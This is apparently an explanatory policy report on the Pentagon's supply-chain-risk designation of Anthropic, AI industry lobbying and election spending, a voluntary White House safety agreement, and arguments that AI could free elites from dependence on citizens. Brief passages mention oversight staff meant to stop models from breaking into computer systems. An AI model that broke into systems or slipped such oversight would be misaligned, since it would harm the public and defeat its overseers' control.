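A supplier that openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks is hard to describe as an adversary planning sabotage. It is easier to describe as a person who might "manipulate" how a product works, although the other verbs in the same sentence arguably all suggest hidden or hostile acts.

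Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not address free speech. The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a risk. This is probably an error, since that view would have supported the majority.

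The wording of the laws does not fully explain why Katsas and Lin disagreed about the department's motive. Katsas noted that the department had given Anthropic a contract and tried to expand the relationship even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Because the department acted only when negotiations failed, Katsas inferred that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal. Lin attributed the action to the publicity, noting that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a supply-chain risk, and that the department raised that risk only after the quarrel became public.

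The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement. The breadth of the response is better evidence, since a department that only wanted a different contract term had no need to stop the Treasury from using Claude or to threaten companies over work unrelated to the military. That supports Lin's explanation of the wider measures, which were not at issue before the D.C. Circuit. It is much weaker evidence of why the department removed Claude from its own systems.

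### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

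Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words describe different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for such a prediction. The petition was still pending in late November.

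Until a court rules otherwise, the War Department may keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with most of the civilian agencies she found had acted unlawfully. The government appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### How well the bargaining account fits

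The government had other suppliers, so it should have been able to hold out if bargaining power depends on outside options. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Some civilian agencies found Claude easy to give up. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

Military systems were harder to change. Hegseth gave the department six months to replace Claude and told Anthropic to keep supplying the model in the meantime. The delay makes little sense if he seriously feared sabotage, and more sense if replacing Claude quickly would have disrupted important work. Trade associations said their members had to re-engineer products for defence customers. One of Anthropic's partners did switch to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

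This lock-in gave Anthropic less leverage than a hosted model would have, because the company could not switch off the installed copies and the department could replace them at its own pace. It is unclear how far the replacement has progressed. The Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but government lawyers told Lin that agencies had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. She attributed this to her order suspending the ban.

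The legal designation was also narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to a law-firm note, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government told Lin's court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers under the § 3252 designation. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, though the department reserved the right to forbid that separately.

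The contract brought Anthropic at most $100 million a year, or about 0.1% of its annualised revenue as of late November. The threat to its other business was far larger. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 and at least half its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

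A firm that cared only about money would probably have accepted the department's terms unless it expected the courts to help. If the threatened loss was $3 billion and Anthropic thought it had a 90% chance of stopping the measures quickly, the expected loss would be $300 million, which is much easier to risk for the sake of a reputation. Lin suspended most of the measures within four weeks, and investors were not deterred for long. Anthropic's record stock market listing came less than two months after its defeat in the D.C. Circuit.

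The company may also have meant what it said about the two limits. It gave up most of its other restrictions, offered to help a competitor take over, and risked far more money than the contract was worth. It is harder to explain as bargaining why the government announced a punishment while its negotiator thought a deal was close. Lin argues that officials punished Anthropic partly to warn other AI firms, and might then quietly have signed a contract with it.

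### The government's interest in Mythos

Within six weeks of the ban, Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that was much harder to replace. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use Mythos for defensive cyber security. It had briefed senior officials first, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met White House officials and discussed working together. The district court also cites news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so part of the department was reportedly adopting Mythos while the department called Anthropic a security risk.

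These events fit the bargaining account well, because officials became more cooperative when they had no close substitute. They are also evidence against the claim that officials were afraid of Anthropic, since the government would hardly want help with its most sensitive software from a company it suspected of sabotage.

However, access to Mythos did not resolve the dispute over military use in Anthropic's favor. The department kept defending the designation in court. The government also kept control over who else could use Mythos, which its own officials badly wanted, through the June export order and its approval of partner lists.

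### A private veto or a punished critic

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, voters choose a president, Congress makes the laws, and a company should not add its own prohibitions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, compared with 15 supporting Anthropic.

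The best evidence for the veto reading is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack should not have to wait for a software executive to answer the phone. Anthropic could not physically have enforced such a rule, but an official who took the contract seriously would have had to follow it.

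Still, "veto" is a poor description of a condition that the department had accepted for two years and could escape by buying from another supplier. An arms maker that refuses to build cluster bombs does not gain command of the army. The comparison would fail if every leading developer refused the same use, but in February 2026 not all of them did, as Hegseth himself told Amodei.

The opposite reading is that the state punished a supplier for its views. The wider ban and the orders to contractors strongly support this reading, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling supports the department's ordinary right to reject a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The department could have done that by declining to renew the contract, without labelling the company a national security risk. Instead, it invoked a rarely used statute, as the law blog Notice & Comment points out.

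Other suppliers have reason to worry about the ruling whichever reading is right. CCIA, a technology trade association, backed Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain about their own position. Amodei objected partly on technical grounds, warning that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If a firm can lose its government business for giving such a warning, the next firm may keep quiet, and the officials who decide how to use its model will know less about where it fails.

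## How AI firms influence the rules that bind them

Anthropic's quarrel with the War Department began over one contract, but laws and regulations bind every AI-developing firm, so the firms try to influence these rules long before they take effect. They meet officials, comment on draft rules, fund election campaigns and hire former government employees. Critics tend to call all of this regulatory capture, though much of it is ordinary politics.

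### Capture, lobbying and persuasion

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Some scholars use the term more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who applies it to any process by which "special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That definition would include a charity persuading a ministry to pay for wheelchair ramps.

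*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad laws that no company wanted and good laws that companies lobbied for.

Suppose a draft law gives developers three days to report a serious incident, and a developer asks for 30.

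| What happens next | What to call it |
|---|---|
| The developer's lobbyists make their case, and the legislature keeps the three-day limit. | Lobbying that failed |
| The developer shows that investigators need two weeks to find out what went wrong. Independent engineers agree, and the legislature chooses 15 days. | Honest persuasion |
| The committee's chair accepts 30 days in return for campaign money, and people whom the incident affects get no warning for a month. | Capture |
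| Officials accept 30 days because every expert they know works in the industry, with the same result. | Capture, although nobody behaved corruptly |

A rough test of whether a firm persuaded officials on the merits is whether a neutral expert would have convinced them with the same argument. Few neutral experts are available in AI, and an honest official who defers to a firm can look just like a captured one.

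People also disagree about what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. A weak safety rule may look like good policy to someone who puts innovation first and like regulatory capture to someone who puts safety first.

The best-known theory of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, describes incumbents who want strict rules to keep out new competitors. Most of the experts worried instead that AI firms would get weak rules or none.

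### Why a reform can provoke more spending

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) explains why an industry's influence may not fall when a legislature passes a law against its wishes.

In this model, a small elite and a much larger body of citizens compete in every period to control policy, and the group with more power chooses it. The citizens' power is a fixed amount that democracy gives them, plus or minus an unpredictable amount that depends on how well they happen to organise. The elite's power is its total spending multiplied by how effective that spending is. Each member of the elite has far more at stake than each citizen, so in equilibrium only the elite spends money.

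Suppose a reform gives the citizens η more units of formal power. If the elite has M members and each dollar buys φ units of power, each member spends η/(φM) more. This exactly cancels the reform, so the elite wins as often as before.

A simplified example with one decision and a united industry shows why. A favourable rule is worth $200 million to the industry. The amount the industry would have to spend to match public opposition varies randomly, following an exponential distribution with a mean of $50 million. The industry wins if it spends more than the opposition and the public's formal advantage combined. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

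| Public's formal advantage | What the industry spends | Industry's chance of winning | Industry's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 75% | 81 |
| 30 | 99 | 75% | 51 |
| 70 | 139 | 75% | 11 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Another $1 million is worth spending only if it raises the industry's chance of winning by at least half a percentage point. If the industry fights, it therefore stops spending at about $69 million more than the public's advantage, however large that advantage is. So a weak reform leaves the public no better off and only makes winning more expensive for the industry. If ten firms split the cost equally, an advantage of $30 million costs each of them $3 million. If the advantage exceeds about $81 million, fighting would cost the industry more than it could expect to gain, so it gives up.

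Acemoglu and Robinson reach a similar result. A large enough formal advantage for citizens can end the elite's spending altogether, although the old pattern may survive if everyone expects it to. They also show that the elite's spending only partly offsets a reform that makes its money less effective.

Their historical example is the American South. Former slaves gained the vote after the Civil War, but landowners used violence, intimidation and limits on workers' movement to keep a low-wage plantation system going until the mid-twentieth century.

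The AI industry's political spending fits part of this account. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws, and a month later investors and an OpenAI executive launched the industry's largest political fund. The timing does not prove that the vote caused the spending. The account assumes that every member of the elite wants the same policy, but in 2026 AI money funded both sides of the argument.

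### How firms reach policymakers

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table lists the channels of influence that came up most often.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | What it means |
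|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and taking part in formal consultations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing the researchers whom officials consult |
| Information management | 9 | Choosing what officials find out |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing press coverage |

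Agenda-setting is hard to observe from outside. A vote leaves a record, but a question that nobody raised does not.

This was an early finding from a small sample. The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how well it works. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

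The total is weak evidence of how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They chose 25 of the 100 articles from a collection their own experts had gathered on the subject. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those articles but in only 3% of the other 75, which came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people read each article independently, and at first they agreed completely on only 21. The list also includes "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which a firm can do without changing any policy. Under Wei and colleagues' two conditions, those would be attempts at influence at most.

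Public comments on draft rules offer firmer evidence because anyone can read them. US agencies must invite comments before making most rules and must consider those they receive. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. If firms were getting the rules they wanted by overwhelming officials with technical material, business comments should cite the most evidence.

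A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Equally long comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. Trade associations, which mostly represent the same businesses, cited far more law and government material than their members, so firms may leave the detailed work to them.

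Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to regulatory capture, but they did not test whether the comments changed the final rules. Other research they cite found that businesses have had more influence on final rules than other commenters, despite the evidence gap in AI. A firm with direct access to the head of an agency may have less need to cite evidence in its comments.

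### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Election spending is easier to measure. American companies and wealthy individuals can give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a political committee that campaigns for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Two networks of super PACs accounted for most of the AI industry's spending on the 2026 congressional elections.

The super PAC Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* that the group launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

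Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit related to Public First, on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the party primaries, about 42% of it for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Sledge puts the two networks' total for the race at $21.3 million, which implies that Public First spent about $13 million supporting him, though Stan gives $15 million.

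Bores lost in June, so the side that spent less got the result it wanted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one author of an AI law out of Congress without replacing him with an opponent of such laws. It may still have warned other state legislators that regulating AI can keep them from winning higher office.

The networks were much more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, while it held $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure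 rules.

Its largest spending on a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two of its super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. AI money may therefore have hurt some of the candidates it was meant to help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

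In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. Leading the Future ended the campaign with a little over $20 million.

### How to calculate a win rate

Reports on the election often combine AI money with money from the cryptocurrency industry. The total was about $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The two industries share some donors and methods, but a crypto victory is not evidence of the AI firms' power.

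Crypto's main super PAC network, Fairshake, shows how much a win rate depends on the method of counting.

| Method | Fairshake's result |
|---|---|
| Count every race once (the industry's method) | 86 wins in 93 races, or 92% |
| Count only races in which its candidate was already the favourite | 74 wins in 74 races, or 100% |
| Count only competitive races (White's method) | 10 wins in 18 races, or 56% |
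| Count dollars instead of races | About half of $154.5 million backed losers |

A network can inflate the industry's win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. White's tracker, *Election results*, avoids this by using independent forecasts to separate competitive races (rated "Toss-up" or "Lean") from safe ones (rated "Likely" or "Solid"). For both AI and crypto super PACs, White finds no losses in safe races, but most of the money spent in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

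The critics' method is also biased, because donors spend most where they expect a close or difficult race. A candidate who lost by two points might have lost by four without the money. White's figures also suggest that money is more effective in primaries, where fewer people vote. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and 64% of it ($30.8 million) backed winners.

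None of these rates measures the votes legislators change for fear of becoming the next target. White thinks much of crypto's leverage in Congress came from that fear, and expects that leverage to shrink now that the industry has lost so visibly. The same should apply to AI firms, which were less feared to begin with.

### Appointments in both directions

Several technologists and technology investors took public office after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and former officials joined AI firms.

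| Person | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist | White House adviser on AI and crypto, from January 2025 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz | White House adviser on AI, from early 2025 |
| Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data | Director of the White House science office, from March 2025 |
| Emil Michael | Uber executive | Under secretary at the Pentagon, from May 2025 |
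| Scott Kupor | Managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Director of the federal personnel office, from July 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, from October 2025 |
| George Osborne | British finance minister | OpenAI's head of work with national governments, announced December 2025 |
| Dina Powell McCormick | US deputy national security adviser | President of Meta, from January 2026 |
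| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff | Anthropic board member, from February 2026 |

Some people worked for AI firms and the government at the same time. In June 2025, the US Army made senior executives from OpenAI and Meta part-time officers in its reserve to advise it on technology.

In 2026 Kupor and Michael also became vice chairs of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By then, Kupor's former colleagues Andreessen and Horowitz were the largest known donors to the campaign against state AI laws. Such ties are a plausible route to regulatory capture, but a shared background does not show that either man made a decision because of it. Michael led the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, which is a reason not to assume so.

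Hiring from industry has benefits too. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, von Knebel writes that secondments from companies build expertise but raise worries about the revolving door. If officials refuse all such help, they depend even more on what firms choose to tell them.

Conflicts of interest are clearest when an official still has money at stake. The news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied described ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, the official kept a stake in a company while in office.

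The prospect of a job in industry may make officials reluctant to confront a firm, but it can also encourage them to be tougher. Firms want to hire people who know how to deal with a strict regulator, so they may prefer to recruit a demanding official.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

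Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a plan with four parts:

1. Each company adopts internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. It gives its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into computer systems.
3. It has outsiders assess its controls.
4. An independent committee of its board reviews reports on progress.

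The companies largely wrote the terms of the voluntary accord on AI standards themselves. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the executives had drafted the list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The September document gave no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, set out:

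| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| End of 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic in-house standards for those controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of directors check whether it is complying |

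A company could meet every deadline without anyone having audited a model, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments remain voluntary, and the government has announced no penalty for breaking them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other".

Securities law may incidentally provide a little enforcement, because it penalises false statements that matter to investors, and five of the six signatories belong to companies with publicly traded shares. A listed company that announced an audit and never commissioned one could face lawsuits from its shareholders. Its legal risk would be much lower if it commissioned an undemanding audit, or failed to do something it had only said it aimed to do.

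### Can AI firms regulate themselves?

Supporters of self-regulation argue first that the companies understand their models best and can change an internal standard in weeks, while Congress takes years. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the agreement a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered.

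*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a government regulator could be worse than private governance, because several groups would try to capture a central AI agency. AI firms would want rules that suit them, and so would lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies whose work AI threatens. For example, a medical association might press the agency to forbid AI diagnosis on safety grounds when its real concern was its members' incomes.

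Companies in the nuclear industry have policed one another with some success. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US operators set up an institute that inspects every plant and reports the results to the industry's chief executives. They had a strong common interest, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. But the institute also had help that the AI agreement lacks. Insurers considered its ratings when setting premiums, and a government regulator could shut a dangerous plant.

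The chemical industry's experience was worse. It adopted a safety and environmental code, Responsible Care, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In a 2000 study of American companies, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of the scheme were improving more slowly than non-members. The scheme had no real sanctions at the time.

Sanctions matter because a developer can profit from breaking a promise to audit its models. Suppose a proper audit would delay a model by ten days and cost the developer $200 million in sales. If skipping the audit carries a 20% chance of discovery, the developer has a financial reason to keep its promise only if discovery would cost it more than $1 billion ($200 million ÷ 0.2). A large fine might cost that much, but a few days of bad publicity might not, especially if competitors are also skipping proper audits.

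AI developers are under pressure to hurry. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the cyber security of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The hack has led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

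Auditing is also weaker when the company under review chooses and pays the auditor. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. Many securities with the highest rating later proved almost worthless.

The agreement fairly clearly meets one of the two conditions for capture, since the industry influenced the outcome by drafting it. Whether it harms the public depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Congress was about to pass a binding law, the companies gained a great deal by offering a voluntary substitute. But Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed legislation, so the realistic alternative may have been no federal safety rules. In that case the agreement is a small improvement, unless it makes a stronger law less likely later.

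### The fight over state AI laws

With Congress deadlocked, states have written most of the binding American rules on AI, including laws that require developers to disclose safety information. Many firms would prefer federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws.

AI firms have a reasonable argument for federal pre-emption of state AI laws. A model is the same product in every state, and complying with 50 different laws is expensive, especially for a small company. But pre-emption can replace state rules with a national standard or with nothing. It would also make the rules easier for firms to influence, because they would need to win over one legislature instead of 50.

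In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, with no national standard in its place. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the ban, according to the Financial Times. Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and child safety groups opposed it, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt to block state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year.

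Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband funds from states that kept laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and state legislatures continued to work on AI legislation. Duball reports that by September 2026 they were concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

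| What firms or their backers wanted | Who wanted it | What they had by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-year ban on state AI laws | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | A 99–1 defeat in the Senate |
| A national rulebook that overrides state laws | Leading the Future | An executive order, but no law |
| Light federal regulation | Leading the Future | A voluntary agreement |
| Stronger safeguards | Anthropic, Public First | Some state laws, but no binding federal ones |
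| A slower pace of frontier development | Anthropic's chief executive, among others | Nothing in the four-part agreement |

Firms that wanted light rules did well when the president made the decision and badly when many legislators had to vote in public. The president's support has limits, however, and the same administration tried to drive Anthropic out of government business. The lack of a federal AI law does not prove the industry's strength, because Congress often fails to agree on technology and has not passed a general privacy law either, after decades of trying.

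The firms also opposed one another on important questions. In June 2025, Amodei publicly called the ten-year ban "too blunt", and that September Anthropic endorsed a California safety law that other technology companies had resisted. Anthropic also asked for tighter limits on chip exports to China, while Nvidia lobbied for looser ones. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

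Disagreements among AI developers help officials who know less than the firms do. A senator who hears from one developer that a safety rule is impossible to follow can ask a competitor that already follows it. This check is weakest on questions where the developers' interests align, such as how much of their safety work outsiders may see. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House in September that the developers were "moving together as one".

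## Could control of AI free an elite from the state and the public?

An AI firm that wants a law changed still has to win over people who can refuse, such as senators and judges. Rulers depend on many more people, including workers who produce wealth, taxpayers who hand over part of it, officials who carry out orders and soldiers who enforce them. The most serious warnings about AI and power start from the possibility that machines could do all of this work.

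In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as head of the German government. The regular army would not fight them. But civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

How much people can achieve by refusing to cooperate depends partly on technology. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) recalls that Japan's samurai lost their place in society once conscripted peasants with modern rifles could defeat them. The rifles also made peasants more valuable to the state. Carvalho thinks AI could have the reverse effect by ending the mutual dependence between the owners of capital and their workers. A country's output and military strength would no longer depend on its population, and its elite would have little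 reason to pay for schools or support the unemployed. Carvalho calls this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely outcome bad enough to plan for.

Three arguments develop this idea. In the first, the state stops needing its citizens; in the second, people lose control without anyone planning it; and in the third, a small group seizes power.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. Some oil-rich countries are "rentier states", which live on income from a resource instead of taxes on their citizens, and many of them treat their citizens badly. The argument runs as follows:

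1. States invest in people because people bring in revenue or can threaten the rulers' hold on power.
2. AI will do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people.
3. States will then get their revenue from companies that make or use AI, and spending on people will bring no return.
4. People whose work nobody needs will have little means of forcing the state to spend on them.
5. States will therefore neglect most of their citizens, unless strong institutions prevent it.

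The second premise is the most disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes optimists who doubt that AI will replace most workers entirely. They point out that tractors replaced much farm labour and people found other jobs. If full automation is decades away, so is the curse. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have said that demand for human labour will disappear, but they sell the product that would replace it. Carvalho gives a better reason to take the premise seriously. Earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, so people moved into work that needed thought. If AI thinks better than they do, they may have nowhere to move.

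Automation is also likely to be uneven. A state that ran its offices on AI might still need electricians, nurses and police officers, and a small group of essential workers can have great leverage. In late 1978 a strike by oil workers stopped most of Iran's oil production and helped bring down the Shah, whose government depended largely on oil revenue.

The third premise combines two effects that can occur separately. AI can bring the state revenue, and it can reduce the value of people's work. Only the second changes the state's financial return from spending on people. Suppose a school costs the state 10 and raises its pupils' total lifetime earnings by 50. At a 30% tax rate, the state collects 15 in extra tax and gains 5. If competition from AI cuts the rise in earnings to 20, the state collects 6 and loses 4.

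AI revenue matters because it weakens citizens' leverage over the state. If taxes on workers supply 60% of the budget, workers who withhold half of those taxes cost the state 30% of its revenue. If taxes on workers supply only 10%, the same protest costs it 5%. A state could therefore have little reason to listen to its citizens even when it has good financial reasons to educate them.

Workers may even get richer while this happens. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that wages can rise as labour's share of the economy falls. For example, if automation cuts workers' share from 60% to 50% but raises total output by half, their income rises by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, compared with 0.6). The paper estimates that a lower labour share would raise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examined. But it warns that democracy could suffer if workers own little of the capital.

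The fourth premise understates the power of votes. Pensioners earn little and cannot go on strike, yet many rich democracies spend more on pensions than on schools, partly because pensioners vote. However, votes count only if officials, judges and soldiers respect the result. If AI did their work, whether votes counted would depend largely on who controlled the AI.

So far, AI provides little public revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI together have sales of about $151 billion a year. Even if the US government took all of it, that would equal only about 3% of federal revenue, which was roughly $5.2 trillion in 2025. The calculation leaves out chipmakers and the companies that use AI, but it shows how far the United States is from being a rentier state. The Intelligence Curse suggests watching for budgets that start to resemble those of Norway, where oil supplies about 30% of state revenue, or Saudi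 Arabia, where it supplies 75%.

### What oil did to democracy

The theory of the oil curse has three steps. Oil gives a government money it does not have to raise in taxes. The ruler then keeps taxes low and public spending high, so fewer people demand a say in government. The ruler also pays for the loyalty of the armed forces, which silence those who still demand one. Political Violence at Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the result as "no taxation, no representation".

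Researchers disagree about how well this theory fits the facts. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back as far as 1800 to compare each country with itself at other times, so that permanent features such as geography could not distort the result. They found no sign that oil had held back democracy.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s. Until then, a few large Western companies had kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil, so the rulers of those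 countries had much less money to spend on staying in power.

Lall, who filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates, came to the same conclusion in 2017. But the timing could have other explanations, and Political Violence at a Glance raises the end of the Cold War as one. Many dictators lost foreign support then, and those with oil money could more easily manage without it.

Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei, in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, found that when the world price of oil rose, democracy tended to improve in countries that exported it, apparently because incomes rose. This does not necessarily contradict the studies that found a resource curse, because a jump in prices may have different effects from decades of dependence on oil.

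Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested the theory in reverse by studying 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, these countries' democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100, compared with the general trend among the oil producers in the study. On the same scale, Denmark's best score is 92 and Saudi Arabia's worst is about 1. Government revenue fell after the peak and pro-democracy protests increased, as the theory predicts. Among countries that peaked before 1980, however, the rise in democracy scores was small enough to be due to chance.

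Ross (2013) reviewed the literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and called the evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer "robust". Ross co-wrote both supporting studies by Andersen and colleagues, so Lall's independent result is an important check. Together, these results make it likely that oil has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980, though a difference of 9 points leaves plenty of room for other causes.

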